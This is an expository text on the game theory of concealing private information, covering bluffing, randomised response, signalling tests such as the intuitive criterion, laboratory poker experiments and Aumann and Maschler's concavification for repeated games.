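Harsanyi's 1973 reply is known as *purification*. He supposed that each player's payoffs vary slightly for private reasons, so that almost nobody is exactly indifferent. In the poker game with pot and bet equal to 1, suppose each weak hider gets a private thrill from bluffing that raises its payoff, and each observer has a private reluctance to call that lowers its payoff, with each amount equally likely to be anything from 0 to 0.1. In equilibrium, the hider bluffs if its thrill is worth more than about 0.046, and the observer calls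 if its reluctance is less than about 0.052. Neither player randomises, but to an opponent who cannot see these private values, a weak hider bluffs 54% of the time and an observer calls 52% of the time. If the private values only go up to 0.01, the rates are 50.4% and 50.2%.

Harsanyi proved that, as small private disturbances to the players' payoffs shrink, definite choices based on those payoffs come to produce the probabilities of the mixed equilibrium. The theorem assumes that the players' disturbances are independent and does not cover some exceptional games. It explains why a mixture can be stable, but not how the players find the right payoff thresholds for switching between actions.

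Card players can often randomise with a private card instead of a coin, as long as nobody else sees it. In the stud hand above, 44 cards are not face up, including four 4s, four 9s and four aces. If only the two players were dealt cards and the earlier betting revealed nothing, the hider has a winning card, a 4 or a 9, in 8 cases out of 44. By the formula, it should make a pot-sized bluff with one losing card in nine, or 4 of the 36, so it can bluff when it holds an ace. An observer who sees a bet then counts eight winning cards and four bluffs, ignoring the small effect of the observer's own hidden card, so the chance of a bluff is again 1/3.

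In von Neumann's model of poker, the hider's hand determines whether the hider bluffs. Each player's hand is a number, equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. With a pot-sized bet, the hider bets with hands above 7/9 or below 1/9 and checks with the rest. The hider bluffs with the worst hands because they would almost never win after a check. Bluffs make up a third of all bets, the same share as in the two-type game. *Limit Continuous Poker* (Spears, 2026) solves a variant in which the hider can choose the size of the bet within limits, and shows how both players' strategies depend on those limits.

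### When a self-interested hider plays randomised response

As a benchmark for the coupon game, Chen and colleagues consider a customer who dislikes exposure for its own sake. The customer gains from getting the coupon they like and loses v · ln K, where v measures the dislike of exposure and K is the largest likelihood ratio between the two types. If the coupon is valuable enough, the customer's best choice is to ask for the preferred coupon with probability p, where p(1 − p) = v / Y and Y is the coupon's average value. The customer is more truthful when the coupon is worth more. With two equally likely types, a coupon worth 10 and v = 1, p is about 0.89.

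A customer who has no such dislike but faces the insurer behaves differently. Suppose the two types are equally likely. After seeing the request, the insurer can accuse the customer of being one type, winning 1 from the customer if it is right and losing 2 if it is wrong, or decline to guess. In equilibrium, both types ask for their preferred coupon two times in three. The probability that a request is honest is then 2/3, so an accusation earns the insurer 2/3 × 1 − 1/3 × 2 = 0 on average, the same as declining.

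This is randomised response, and the customer's odds stay the same until the coupon is worth 3. Beyond that, the customer always asks for the coupon it wants. The insurer accuses one customer in ten if the coupon is worth 0.3, and one in two if it is worth 1.5. Chen and colleagues found no game in which a self-interested customer behaves exactly like the one with a built-in dislike of exposure.

The exact form of randomised response, in which both types are truthful equally often, is fragile too. Suppose that 70% of customers are of one type and the coupon is worth 1. The insurer states a probability for the customer's type, and the customer pays it 2 minus twice the square of the error in that probability. The theory then requires that, after either request, the insurer is 75% sure the customer is of the type that matches the coupon. For this to hold, the common type must ask for its own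 coupon 96% of the time and the rare type only 25% of the time, so the rare type does almost all the imitating. A request for the rare coupon has a likelihood ratio of 7, so the protection measured by K is much weaker than the symmetric posteriors suggest.

The game with private valuations, in which no customer randomises, is a case of purification. Suppose the insurer collects 1 for a correct guess and valuations are unrelated to type. If 70% of customers are of the common type, then in equilibrium the 30% of customers who value their own type's coupon least ask for the other one. This requires at least 30% of customers to value their own type's coupon at less than 1. A customer who asks for the rare type's coupon is equally likely to be of either type, because 70% of the rare type and 30% of the common type ask for it. The insurer guesses right 70% of the time, as it would without offering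 any coupon.

Each customer compares the value of the coupon with the expected loss from being found out. Chen and colleagues suggest that this rule may explain why people hide a medical condition from the public but tell their doctor.

### Hiding between two other types

Randomising can also make communication possible where definite messages would fail. *Strategic information transmission with sender's approval* (Forges and Renault, 2020) gives an example with a kidnapper who may be one of three equally likely types. The political type wants prisoners released and dislikes being paid, the mercenary type wants money and dislikes a release, and the opportunist likes both but values money twice as much. The kidnapper sends a message, and the government offers a number of prisoners and an amount of money, up to 100 in total. If the kidnapper rejects the offer, the hostage dies, which the government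 wants above all to avoid.

The political type accepts an offer only if prisoners exceed money by at least 30, and the mercenary type only if money exceeds prisoners by at least 40, so no offer satisfies both. The government is willing to pay a kidnapper with clear-cut demands but wants to give an opportunist as little as possible.

No equilibrium exists in which each type always sends the same message. If the opportunist always imitates the mercenary type, the government offers 40 in money to anyone claiming to be mercenary and 100 prisoners to anyone claiming to be political. The opportunist values these offers at 80 and 100, so it would rather claim to be political. If the opportunist always imitates the political type, the government offers 100 prisoners to anyone claiming to be political and 100 in money to anyone claiming to be mercenary. The opportunist values the money at 200, so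 it would rather claim to be mercenary.

In the partially revealing equilibrium, the opportunist claims to be political with probability 1/3 and mercenary with probability 2/3. After a political message, the government believes the kidnapper is political with probability 3/4 and an opportunist with probability 1/4. After a mercenary message, it believes the kidnapper is mercenary with probability 3/5 and an opportunist with probability 2/5. After a political message, the government's expected gain from giving prisoners to a political kidnapper equals its expected loss from giving them to an opportunist. It is therefore indifferent between offering any number of prisoners from 30 to 100, and can offer 80. After a mercenary message, it offers 40 in money. The opportunist values both offers at 80, so it is willing to randomise.

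The opportunist must claim to be political with probability exactly 1/3. If it did so more often, the government would cut the offer to 30 prisoners, and if it did so less often, the government would raise it to 100. Either change would give the opportunist a reason to send only one of the messages. Mixing protects the opportunist's message but not the whole secret, because each message still rules out one of the three types.

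### Actions that nobody was expected to take

When strong hands are common enough, both poker types always bet, so a check is off-path, meaning it never happens in equilibrium. The observer's beliefs after a check don't matter here, because the observer has nothing to decide at that point. In games where the observer must respond to an off-path action, whether a type can stay hidden may depend on what the observer would believe after seeing that action.

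The standard example comes from a 1987 paper by the economists In-Koo Cho and David Kreps. A hider is strong with probability 0.9 and weak with probability 0.1. The hider has beer or quiche for breakfast, and the observer sees which and decides whether to pick a fight. The strong type prefers beer and the weak type prefers quiche. The preferred breakfast is worth 1 to the hider, and avoiding a fight is worth 2. The observer wants to fight only the weak type.

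In one equilibrium both types have beer, and the observer doesn't fight because the hider is probably strong. In another, both types have quiche, and the observer would fight anyone who had beer, believing they were probably weak. The strong type prefers beer but has quiche because of this belief, which is never tested and makes little sense.

Cho and Kreps proposed the *intuitive criterion*, a test of the observer's beliefs after an off-path action. The test first excludes every type that would do worse with the action than in the equilibrium, whatever reasonable response the observer made. The equilibrium fails if some remaining type would be certain to gain from the action once the observer believes that only the remaining types could have taken it.

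In the quiche equilibrium, the weak type gets its favourite breakfast and avoids a fight, which earns it 3. Beer could give it at most 2, so it would never switch. The strong type earns 2 and could earn 3 with beer if the observer didn't fight. An observer who reasons this way concludes that a beer drinker is strong and doesn't fight, so the strong type switches and the equilibrium fails. The beer equilibrium survives because the strong type already earns the maximum there. Only the weak type could want to switch to quiche, so the observer would be right to fight anyone who did. The weak type can therefore stay hidden by imitating the strong one, but this reasoning rules out the equilibrium in which the strong type imitates the weak one.

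One of the two main objections to the criterion, which Cho and Kreps attributed to Joseph Stiglitz, is that it stops the chain of reasoning too early. Take a job market in which 99% of workers are able and produce 2, the rest produce 1, and employers pay what they expect a worker to produce. A unit of schooling costs an able worker 0.5 and a less able one 1, and it adds nothing to output. If nobody gets any schooling, everyone earns 1.99. The criterion rules out this outcome. If employers took a worker with 0.015 units of schooling to be able, they would pay 2. After the cost of schooling, an able worker would be left with 1.9925, which is a gain, and a less able one with 1.985, which is a loss, so employers should conclude that such a worker is able.

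But if all the able workers got 0.015 units, employers would infer that a worker without schooling was less able and pay 1. Less able workers would then also want the schooling, so employers could no longer infer ability from it. The inference meant to break the equilibrium therefore fails once workers act on it.

The other objection is to the outcome the criterion selects. In this market the only outcome that passes has the able workers getting one full unit of schooling, which leaves them with 1.5 and the less able with 1. Everyone is worse off than at 1.99. The able workers would get this much schooling even if only one worker in a million were less able, but they would get none if every worker were able. George Mailath, Masahiro Okuno-Fujiwara and Andrew Postlewaite raised this objection in 1993 and proposed a different test, which can keep an equilibrium in which the types pool.

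The criterion also assumes that unexpected actions are deliberate. If the observer thinks an off-path action was a slip and that all types slip equally often, its posterior should stay at the prior.

### Bluffing in the laboratory

Experimenters have tested the equilibrium's precise predictions with simplified poker. Rapoport, Erev and colleagues (1997), in *Randomization and Adaptive Learning in a Simplified Poker Game*, had thirty pairs of subjects play three such games. The results did not support the equilibrium, either for individuals or on average. Informed players bluffed less often than predicted, and uninformed players called too often.

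Van Essen and Wooders (2013), in *Blind Stealing*, found the opposite error among bluffers. They recruited 34 students with experience of online poker and 42 without, and each subject played up to 200 hands against the same opponent. The deck had one ace and three kings, and each player got one card. The first player put 1 chip into the pot and the second put in 2. The first player then folded or bet 3 more, and the second could fold or call a bet for 2 more. An ace won the pot, and two kings split it. One player in each pair then won $50 in a lottery, with a chance proportional to their chips, so that risk aversion would not affect play.

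In equilibrium a player always bets with an ace and bets with a king half the time. The opponent always calls with an ace and calls with a king three times in four. With a king, the subjects actually did the following:

| | Bet with a king | Called with a king |
|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium | 50% | 75% |
| Experienced players | 65.6% | 74.3% |
| Other students | 69.0% | 78.5% |

Practice helped the students. Their rate of bluffing fell from 72.5% in the first hundred hands to 65.3% in the second hundred, about the same as the experienced players' rate, which did not change. Individuals varied much more than the theory predicts. In the first hundred hands, 18 of the 34 experienced players and 30 of the 42 students bet at a rate significantly different from the equilibrium rate.

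Some players were also predictable. Three students bet every time they had a king, and four always called. Four students always bet with a king if they had folded their previous king. An attentive opponent could exploit that pattern even if the students' overall rate of betting with a king were correct.

The experienced players' average calling rate was close to the equilibrium prediction, but that rate was not the best reply to these opponents. Against someone who bets with a king 65.6% of the time, a player who holds a king and faces a bet should put the chance of an ace at 43%, rather than the equilibrium 50%. Calling then earns about 0.27 chips more than folding, so these players should have called every time. However, they could not know how often their opponents bet with a king, and they saw the other card only when somebody called.

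Economists have a model for observers who infer too little from actions. In a *cursed equilibrium*, which Erik Eyster and Matthew Rabin introduced in 2005, players know how often each action occurs but underestimate how much it depends on the type. A number χ between 0 and 1 measures the mistake, and the observer's belief after an action becomes

(1 − χ) · posterior + χ · prior

At χ = 0 the observer applies Bayes' rule correctly, and at χ = 1 it learns nothing from the action. In the poker game with a pot-sized bet and even odds, the observer calls only if it thinks the chance of a bluff is at least 1/3. With χ = 0.5 it reaches that belief when the true chance is only 1/6, so a player with a weak hand can bluff only one time in five. The observer still calls half the time, because the bluffer's payoffs haven't changed, and the hider earns no more than before. Once χ exceeds 2/3, the observer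 calls every bet and a player with a weak hand never bluffs.

Rapoport and colleagues' subjects bluffed too little and called too much, which is consistent with a strongly cursed observer. Van Essen and Wooders' subjects bluffed more than in equilibrium, whereas the model predicts less bluffing. The experiments differ in several ways, so it is hard to say which difference matters. Rapoport and colleagues did not select subjects for poker experience, presented the game in mostly abstract terms and gave private information only to the player who moved first.

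When doing nothing is the best way for a hider to protect its secret, it benefits more from observers who infer too little. In one example, candidates care about policy and can decline to state their positions. Rational voters infer that a silent candidate holds an unpopular view, so all but the most extreme candidates speak up. Cursed voters underestimate the connection between silence and a candidate's views, so moderate and extreme candidates can both keep quiet.

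## When to reveal everything, nothing or a part

The bluffer in the stud hand acts only once. A hider that meets the same observer repeatedly with the same type must also decide how much of its secret to reveal. Aumann and Maschler solved this problem for zero-sum games in which the observer sees every action but not the payoffs. They worked out how much each possible belief of the observer is worth to the hider, and which beliefs the hider can bring about.

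### Producing a chosen spread of beliefs

The observer's posteriors always average to the prior. Aumann and Maschler proved the converse, known as the *splitting lemma*, that a hider can produce any spread of posteriors that averages to the prior.

Let s be a signal, which may be an action or a message. Suppose the hider wants signal s to occur with probability λ(s) and to leave the observer with the posterior μ(θ | s) on each type θ. These targets average to the prior if, for every θ,

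Σ over s of λ(s) · μ(θ | s) = p(θ)

The hider hits all the targets at once if type θ sends signal s with probability

β(s | θ) = λ(s) · μ(θ | s) / p(θ)

To prove this, we first check that these numbers are probabilities. None is negative, and for each type they add up to p(θ) / p(θ) = 1. Next, the overall probability of signal s is the sum of p(θ) · β(s | θ) over the types. This equals λ(s) times the sum of the posteriors μ(θ | s), which is 1, so the signal occurs as often as intended. Finally, Bayes' rule gives the posterior p(θ) · β(s | θ) / λ(s), which is μ(θ | s). (A type with a prior of zero never occurs, so its mixture doesn't matter.)

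Suppose the smuggler's buyer is equally likely to be in the north or south port. The smuggler wants the patrol to end up 3/4 sure of the north port half the time, and 3/4 sure of the south port the other half. By the formula, a smuggler with a northern buyer should send the "north" signal with probability (1/2 × 3/4) / (1/2) = 3/4, and one with a southern buyer should send it with probability 1/4.

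The lemma also gives the betting rates we found earlier for the poker bluff from the observer's indifference. With a pot-sized bet and even odds of a strong hand, the player bets three times in four, and the observer's belief in a strong hand is 2/3 after a bet and 0 after a check. By the formula, strong hands bet with probability (3/4 × 2/3) / (1/2) = 1 and weak hands with probability (3/4 × 1/3) / (1/2) = 1/2.

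A hider needs a separate signal for each posterior it wants the observer to reach. If it has only two actions, it can use a sequence of them as a signal, so three rounds provide eight signals. The rounds spent on signalling may lower the hider's payoff, but in a long game this hardly affects its average payoff.

### Three games with different answers

Renault illustrates the choice with three games. In each, the hider is type a or type b with equal probability. In every round, the hider picks a row and the observer picks a column at the same time. The tables show what the observer pays the hider. Both players then see the row and column, but the observer does not see the payment, which could reveal the type.

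In one game the hider can use its secret openly at no cost:

| | Type a, Left | Type a, Right | Type b, Left | Type b, Right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Bottom | 0 | −1 | 0 | 0 |

A hider that plays Top as type a and Bottom as type b earns 0 in every round, the highest payoff in the table. The observer knows the type after one round but can't use this, because the hider gets 0 whichever column the observer picks. A hider that ignored its secret would face the average of the two matrices, which has −1/2 in two opposite corners and 0 in the others. The best it could do is toss a coin each round and lose 1/4 a round on average.

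Another of the games is the smuggler's. Type a has a buyer in the north, Top means sailing north, and Left means that the patrol guards the south:

| | Type a, Left | Type a, Right | Type b, Left | Type b, Right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bottom | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

As we found earlier, the smuggler does better here in the long run by tossing a coin than by sailing straight to the buyer. The average matrix has 1/2 in two opposite corners, so the toss earns 1/4 against either column. The patrol can also toss a coin to hold an uninformed smuggler to 1/4.

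Revealing part of the secret doesn't help in this game. Suppose the smuggler moves the patrol's belief to 3/4 in favour of the north and then stops revealing anything. In the average matrix, a successful trip is then worth 3/4 in the north and 1/4 in the south. Because the patrol mostly guards the north, the smuggler does best to sail there only one time in four, and earns 3/16 a round. By symmetry, the smuggler earns the same if the belief moves to 1/4. This is less than the 1/4 a round it earns by revealing nothing.

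If the number of rounds is fixed and known, the smuggler can safely use the secret in the last one, because the patrol has no later round in which to use the information. Over ten nights, tossing a coin on the first nine and sailing to the buyer on the tenth earns 9 × 1/4 + 1/2 = 2.75, compared with 2.5 for tossing the coin every night.

In the remaining game the observer has a third column:

| | Type a, Left | Type a, Middle | Type a, Right | Type b, Left | Type b, Middle | Type b, Right |
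|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 4 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 4 | −2 |
| Bottom | 4 | 0 | −2 | 0 | 4 | 2 |

Here Left and Middle are guesses about the type. If the observer plays Middle, it loses nothing against type a and 4 against type b, whichever row the hider plays. Left does the reverse. Right lets the observer avoid guessing. It gives the hider 2 if the row fits the type (Top for a, Bottom for b) and −2 if it doesn't.

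A hider that always plays the fitting row reveals its type, and the observer then guesses correctly and pays 0. If the hider ignores its secret, the average matrix is

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Bottom | 2 | 2 | 0 |

so the observer plays Right and again pays 0.

Now suppose the hider makes one draw at the start. It picks the fitting row with probability r and the other row with probability 1 − r, and then plays the row it picked in every round. An observer who sees Top believes with probability r that the type is a. Guessing a by playing Middle costs the observer 4(1 − r) on average, and Right costs it 2r − 2(1 − r) = 4r − 2. The observer picks the cheaper column, so the hider secures the smaller of these two numbers:

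| Probability of the fitting row | Cost to the observer of guessing | Cost to the observer of Right | The hider secures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 0.75 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.4 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 |

The best choice is r = 3/4, where the two losses are equal. The observer's belief then moves from 1/2 to 3/4 or 1/4. We can check the value by weighting the two matrices by the new belief. After Top, the hider's row gives the hider 3, 1 and 1 against Left, Middle and Right. After Bottom, it gives 1, 3 and 1. The hider therefore gets at least 1 a round, whatever the observer does.

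The hider has to keep playing the row it draws at the start. If it draws Top, it plays Top in every later round whichever type it is, so those rounds have a likelihood ratio of 1 and the observer's belief in type a stays at 3/4. If the hider drew afresh in every round, two Tops in a row would raise the odds on type a to 9 to 1, and the observer could then play Middle with an expected loss of only 0.4. After many rounds the observer would be almost certain of the type.

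Against any given column, a type-a hider does at least as well with Top as with Bottom, but one that has drawn Bottom may still have reason to keep it. Suppose the observer answers Top by mixing Middle and Right equally, and Bottom by mixing Left and Right equally. Type a then gets (0 + 2)/2 = 1 with Top and (4 − 2)/2 = 1 with Bottom, and the same is true of type b, so neither type minds which row it draws. Type a could gain briefly by switching from Bottom to Top later, but the observer would see the switch and, since type b would lose by it, could conclude that the type is a.

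### The value of ignoring the secret

These three answers come from a single construction. Let p be the observer's probability that the type is a, and let u(p) be the value of the game in which the hider ignores its secret. That game is played on the average matrix, where each entry is p times the entry for type a plus (1 − p) times the entry for type b. In the smuggler's game, for example, the average matrix gives a payoff of p for a successful trip north and 1 − p for a successful trip south. The smuggler can guarantee an expected payoff of p(1 − p) by sailing north with probability 1 − p, and the patrol can prevent a higher one, so u(p) = p(1 − p).

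We can draw u as a curve, with p running from 0 to 1 along the bottom:

- In the game where using the secret is free, u(p) = −p(1 − p). The curve starts at 0, sags to −1/4 in the middle and returns to 0.
- In the smuggler's game, u(p) = p(1 − p). The curve is an arch that reaches 1/4 in the middle.
- In the three-column game, the graph is shaped like the letter M. It rises in a straight line from 0 to 1 at p = 1/4, falls to 0 at p = 1/2, rises to 1 again at p = 3/4 and falls to 0 at p = 1.

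A function is *concave* if a straight line between two points of its graph never passes above the graph. An arch is concave, but a sagging curve or an M is not. The *concavification* of u, written cav u, is the smallest concave function that is nowhere below u. Its graph has the shape of a string laid over the graph of u and pulled tight from end to end. The string runs flat at 0 over the sagging curve and follows the arch exactly. On the M, it follows the outer legs but runs straight across the dip at height 1. At p = 1/2, cav u is therefore 0, 1/4 and 1 in the three games.

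The same function is the best average of u that any spread of posteriors can give:

cav u(p) = max of Σ over s of λ(s) · u(p(s)), over all spreads with Σ over s of λ(s) · p(s) = p

Here p(s) is the posterior on type a after signal s. To see why, take any concave function that is nowhere below u. By concavity, its value at p is at least its average over the spread, which is at least the average of u. The best average is itself a concave function of p, because the hider can combine two spreads into one. It is also never below u, because the hider can choose not to spread the belief.

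If the string touches the curve of u at the prior, the hider loses nothing by ignoring its secret. If the string runs straight from one end of the graph to the other above the curve, the hider should reveal everything. Otherwise, it should move the observer's belief to one of the two nearest points, on either side of the prior, where the string meets the curve. In the three-column game, the hider should reveal a part if the prior is between 1/4 and 3/4, and nothing otherwise.

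If the prior on type a is 0.4, for instance, the string still meets the curve at 1/4 and 3/4. The belief must average to the prior, so it should move to 3/4 with probability 0.3 and to 1/4 with probability 0.7. By the splitting lemma, type a draws Top with probability 0.3 × 0.75 / 0.4 = 9/16, and type b with probability 0.3 × 0.25 / 0.6 = 1/8. The hider still earns 1 a round, and only the odds of the first draw have changed.

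### How the hider secures the concavified value

The hider picks the spread of posteriors that reaches cav u(p) and draws a signal s with the probabilities the splitting lemma prescribes. It then ignores its type and plays, in every round, an optimal mixture for the average matrix at the posterior p(s). Its actions depend on its type only through the signal, so the observer learns nothing beyond the signal. Even an observer that knows the whole plan and the signal can't hold the hider's expected payoff below u(p(s)) in any round. The average of u(p(s)) over the signals is cav u(p), so the hider secures cav u(p).

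The hider doesn't need to send messages to do this, as Tomala (2021) shows in *Bayesian games, Repeated Games, Information Design and Persuasion*. Suppose the hider announces its signal before play, which secures the average just described. If the observer doesn't hear the announcement, it has fewer strategies to choose from, so the hider does at least as well. But a signal that nobody hears is just a private draw, which the hider could always make. The hider therefore secures cav u(p) without announcing anything, in a game of any length, including a single round.

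In a short game the hider may do better than cav u(p), as the smuggler does on the last night. Aumann and Maschler proved that the hider cannot do so in the long run, because the observer has a strategy that limits the hider to cav u(p).

The difference between cav u(p) and u(p) is the long-run value of knowing the secret. At even odds, it is 1/4 in the game where the hider loses nothing by using the secret, 0 in the smuggler's game and 1 in the three-column game. It is never negative, because the hider can always ignore the secret.

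Some hiders care about more than their average payoff. An investor, for example, may also dislike fluctuating profits. In *The Maxmin Value of Repeated Games with Incomplete Information on One Side*, Castellon Koltun, Lehrer and Solan (2025) proved that the most a hider can guarantee is still cav u, provided that changing a finite number of rounds does not change the payoff. The hider needs to reveal information only once, at the start. If it revealed information gradually, the observer could wait until it had finished before replying optimally, and the wait would not affect the payoff. An observer that knows the hider's strategy can keep the hider's payoff from exceeding cav u, but in one of the paper's examples no single observer strategy does this against every hider. The theorem does not cover hiders that discount the future, for whom the early rounds matter most.

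### One secret in two games

A hider may use the same secret in more than one game at once. *Information Spillover in Multiple Zero-sum Games* (2021) gives an example in which the best strategy for one game moves the observer's belief to 1/4 or 3/4, while the best strategy for the other reveals nothing. If the observers see the actions in both games, the hider can't get the full value of each.

The smuggler's game and the three-column game conflict when one observer plays both against the same hider. Played separately at even odds, they are worth 1/4 and 1 to the hider, or 1.25 in total. When they are played together, a hider that reveals nothing earns 1/4 in the smuggler's game and 0 in the other. If it moves the observer's belief to 3/4 or 1/4, it earns 3/16 and 1, a total of about 1.19. This is the best it can do in the long run, because the string over the sum of the two curves has that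 height at p = 1/2. The hider earns 1/16 less per round in the smuggler's game than it would if it played that game alone, because it reveals part of the secret to earn 1 in the other.

### Finding the best spread by computer

With two types, we can read the answer off a graph. With many types and large matrices, we have to search for the best posteriors, and finding the value u at each candidate is itself an optimisation problem. The search is non-convex, so a method that improves a first guess step by step can get stuck at a spread that isn't the best. *Solving two-person zero-sum repeated games of incomplete information* (Gilpin and Sandholm, 2008) gives an algorithm that approximates cav u as closely as the user wants. For a fixed number of types, its running time grows only polynomially with the number of actions and the accuracy required. The solution also gives the hider's first draw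 and the mixtures it should play afterwards.

### When interests are not opposed

In a zero-sum game, the hider's guarantee holds whatever the observer believes about the hider's strategy. If the two sides' interests partly agree, the signals have to be credible, so each type must be willing to send the signals its mixture prescribes.

Tomala gives an example with two equally likely types, in which the hider only sends a message and the observer then picks one of five actions. The hider's payoff depends only on the action. The observer picks an action worth 0 to the hider if it thinks the types are equally likely, 1 if it is certain of either type, and 3 if it is 3/4 sure of either type. The hider therefore does best with the same randomisation as in the three-column game, where each type sends its own message with probability 3/4. Both messages lead to a payoff of 3, so neither type gains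 by changing its probabilities.

More often, every type prefers the same message. Suppose the observer invests only if it is at least 2/3 sure of type a, the prior probability of type a is 1/2, and both types want the investment. If some message led to an investment, both types would always send it. The message would then carry no information, so the observer would not invest.

The hider could do better if it could publicly commit to its mixtures before learning its type. Type a would always send the favourable message and type b would send it half the time. The message would raise the observer's belief to 2/3, and the observer would invest three times in four. Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow analysed this kind of commitment in 2011 under the name *Bayesian persuasion*. The sender's best payoff is again a concavification, here of its payoff as a function of the observer's belief. Forges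 (2019), in *Games with incomplete information*, traces the tools for studying both persuasion and unverifiable messages back to Aumann and Maschler's repeated games.

### Using or hiding a secret in the laboratory

Would people who know a secret use it to the extent the theory recommends? Jacquemet and Koessler (2011), in *Using or Hiding Private Information?*, a working paper that they published in revised form in 2013, tested this with students and other volunteers recruited by a laboratory at the University of Strasbourg. Each game used one of three pairs of matrices:

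- In the *concealing* game, the payoffs were those of the smuggler's game multiplied by 10.
- In the *partial* game, the payoffs were those of the three-column game multiplied by 1.5, plus 3.
- In the *revealing* game, type a earned 6 or 4 with Top, depending on the column, and 0 with Bottom. Type b earned 4 or 6 with Bottom and 0 with Top.

In the revealing game, unlike Renault's, the observer can gain from learning the type. A hider that uses its secret openly earns 5 on average in the first round and 4 in each later round, once the observer knows which column to play. This is still more than the 2.5 it would earn by ignoring the secret.

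Each pair of subjects kept the same roles throughout and played one kind of game 20 times, four times at each length from one to five rounds. They learned the type and the payoffs only at the end of each game. There were 33 pairs in the concealing game, 12 in the revealing game and 11 in the partial game. Another 23 pairs played the concealing game with neither player knowing the type. Subjects earned a euro for each point of their average payoff in three randomly chosen games.

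The hiders' average payoffs per round were close to the theory:

| Rounds in the game | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revealing game, theory | 5.00 | 4.50 | 4.33 | 4.25 | 4.20 |
| Revealing game, observed | 4.71 | 4.65 | 4.40 | 4.36 | 4.21 |
| Partial game, theory | 6.00 | 4.50 | 4.50 | 4.50 | 4.50 |
| Partial game, observed | 5.52 | 5.22 | 4.45 | 4.60 | 4.75 |
| Concealing game, theory | 5.00 | 3.75 | 3.33 | 3.21 | 3.07 |
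| Concealing game, observed | 4.62 | 3.14 | 3.53 | 3.09 | 2.65 |
| Concealing game, nobody informed | 2.19 | 2.50 | 2.85 | 2.47 | 2.10 |

The theoretical values in the concealing game are above the long-run value of 2.5 because the hider can use its secret in the last round. In games of up to three rounds, the hider's best plan is to toss a coin until the last round. In longer games, it does better to reveal a little of the secret earlier. With four rounds, for example, type a should open with Top with probability 4/7 and type b with probability 3/7.

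Subjects used their secret when they should have. In the revealing game, they played the row that fits their type at least 94% of the time in every round. In the partial game, they played it between about two thirds and nine tenths of the time, while the theoretical optimum is 75% in the middle rounds of longer games.

They were much worse at hiding. In the first round of a two-round concealing game, hiders should have played the fitting row half the time, but they played it 89% of the time. An observer that replied as well as possible would have held these hiders to about 2.8 a round. The hiders earned 3.14, so the observers did not fully exploit the leak, but they did notice it. In later rounds, they earned 7.8 points out of 10 when the hider had mostly played the fitting row, and 4.0 when it had mostly played the other.

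The hiders were more careful in longer games, where they had more to lose. In the first round, they played the fitting row 79% of the time in three-round games, 73% in four-round games and 58% in five-round games. Within a game, they used the secret more as the end approached. In five-round games the rate rose from 58% in the first round to 98% in the last, whereas the optimal rate stays close to one half until the final rounds.

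An earlier experiment by Nick Feltovich on a two-round version had also found that informed players used their information too much, which suggested that people might do worse in long games with a secret than without one. Jacquemet and Koessler found instead that informed hiders earned more than uninformed ones at every length. But the margin in five-round games was only about half a point, and the informed hiders' average of 2.65 was not significantly above the theoretical 2.5 for somebody without the secret. Five rounds are also few for testing a theory of the long run. In the abstract of the published article, Jacquemet and Koessler are more cautious about the numbers than in the working paper. They write that the value of information does not always match the prediction, though it is never negative and falls as the game gets longer.

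In later experiments, Lee (2023), in *Feigning ignorance for long-term gains*, found the same weakness in a two-stage game of hide-and-seek where one player could spy on the other. A spy could earn more by pretending at first not to know where the opponent was. Many spies did not do this, although they mostly predicted their opponents' suspicions correctly, and they improved only moderately with practice.

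People can nevertheless imitate ignorance well when asked to. In the two experiments of *Pretending Not to Know Reveals a Capacity for Model-Based Self-Simulation*, 1,001 adults saw the solution to a game of Battleship or Hangman and then played as if they hadn't. They needed about as many guesses as genuine players and hesitated in similar places, and other people could not tell the two apart. The pretenders had nothing to gain by using what they knew, whereas a hider in Strasbourg had to give up points in the current round to conceal its type. Hiders in the repeated games may therefore find it harder to pass up an immediate gain than to feign ignorance.

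## How fast repeated actions use up the secret

In a repeated game the observer sees many actions by the same type, so a mixture that reveals little in one round can still reveal the type if the hider keeps using it. How fast this happens limits how much the hider can gain from its secret in a game of a given length.

### A small lean, repeated

Suppose the smuggler sends the boat to the buyer's port with probability 0.6 and to the other port with probability 0.4, and makes a new draw every night. Both types use both ports, so no boat rules out a type, and one boat moves an even prior only to 0.6 or 0.4. Each boat multiplies the odds that the buyer is at the port it sails to by the likelihood ratio, 1.5.

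Likelihood ratios from separate nights multiply, so it is easier to add their logarithms. A boat to the buyer's port raises the log-odds on the true type by ln 1.5, or about 0.405, and a boat to the other port lowers them by the same amount. The expected change per night is

(0.6 − 0.4) × ln 1.5 ≈ 0.081

Odds of 100 to 1 correspond to log-odds of about 4.6. The expected log-odds reach that level after about 57 nights, but individual runs vary a lot. The patrol's best guess is the port that has had more boats, which is right 68% of the time after 5 boats, 85% after 25 and 94% after 57. The odds sometimes favour the wrong port for a while, but they reach 100 to 1 in its favour in fewer than one run in a hundred.

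The patrol's best choice each night is to guard the likelier port, so the smuggler's expected earnings are 0.6 times the chance that the patrol guesses wrong. They are 0.3 on the first night, more than the 0.25 from tossing a fair coin, but fall to 0.24 on the second and third nights. After four nights they total 0.99, against 1.00 from tossing the coin. Even if the game never ends, the total stays below 7.5, which tossing the coin would earn on average in thirty nights.

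Halving the lean makes the secret last about four times as long, because each boat is weaker evidence and the boats to the buyer's port outnumber the others by a smaller margin. With probabilities of 0.55 and 0.45, the expected log-odds grow by only 0.020 a night and take about 230 nights to reach the equivalent of 100 to 1.

### Drawing once and reusing the result

The hider in the three-column game keeps evidence from building up by randomising once and reusing the result. This wouldn't work for the smuggler, because the patrol would know after the first boat where every later one was going, and the smuggler would earn nothing from the second night on.

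Surveys that repeatedly ask people the same question have this problem too, and can solve it by randomising each person's answer once and reusing the result. *RAPPOR* (Erlingsson, Pihur and Korolova, 2014) describes the system that Google used to collect daily statistics from Chrome users who had agreed to send them. In ordinary randomised response with two coins, each answer has a likelihood ratio of 3. Starting from even odds, if a respondent tosses new coins every day, the expected log-odds for the true answer pass the equivalent of 100 to 1 within nine answers. If the respondent says "yes" 75 times in 100, the probability that the true answer is "no" is 1.39 × 10⁻²⁴.

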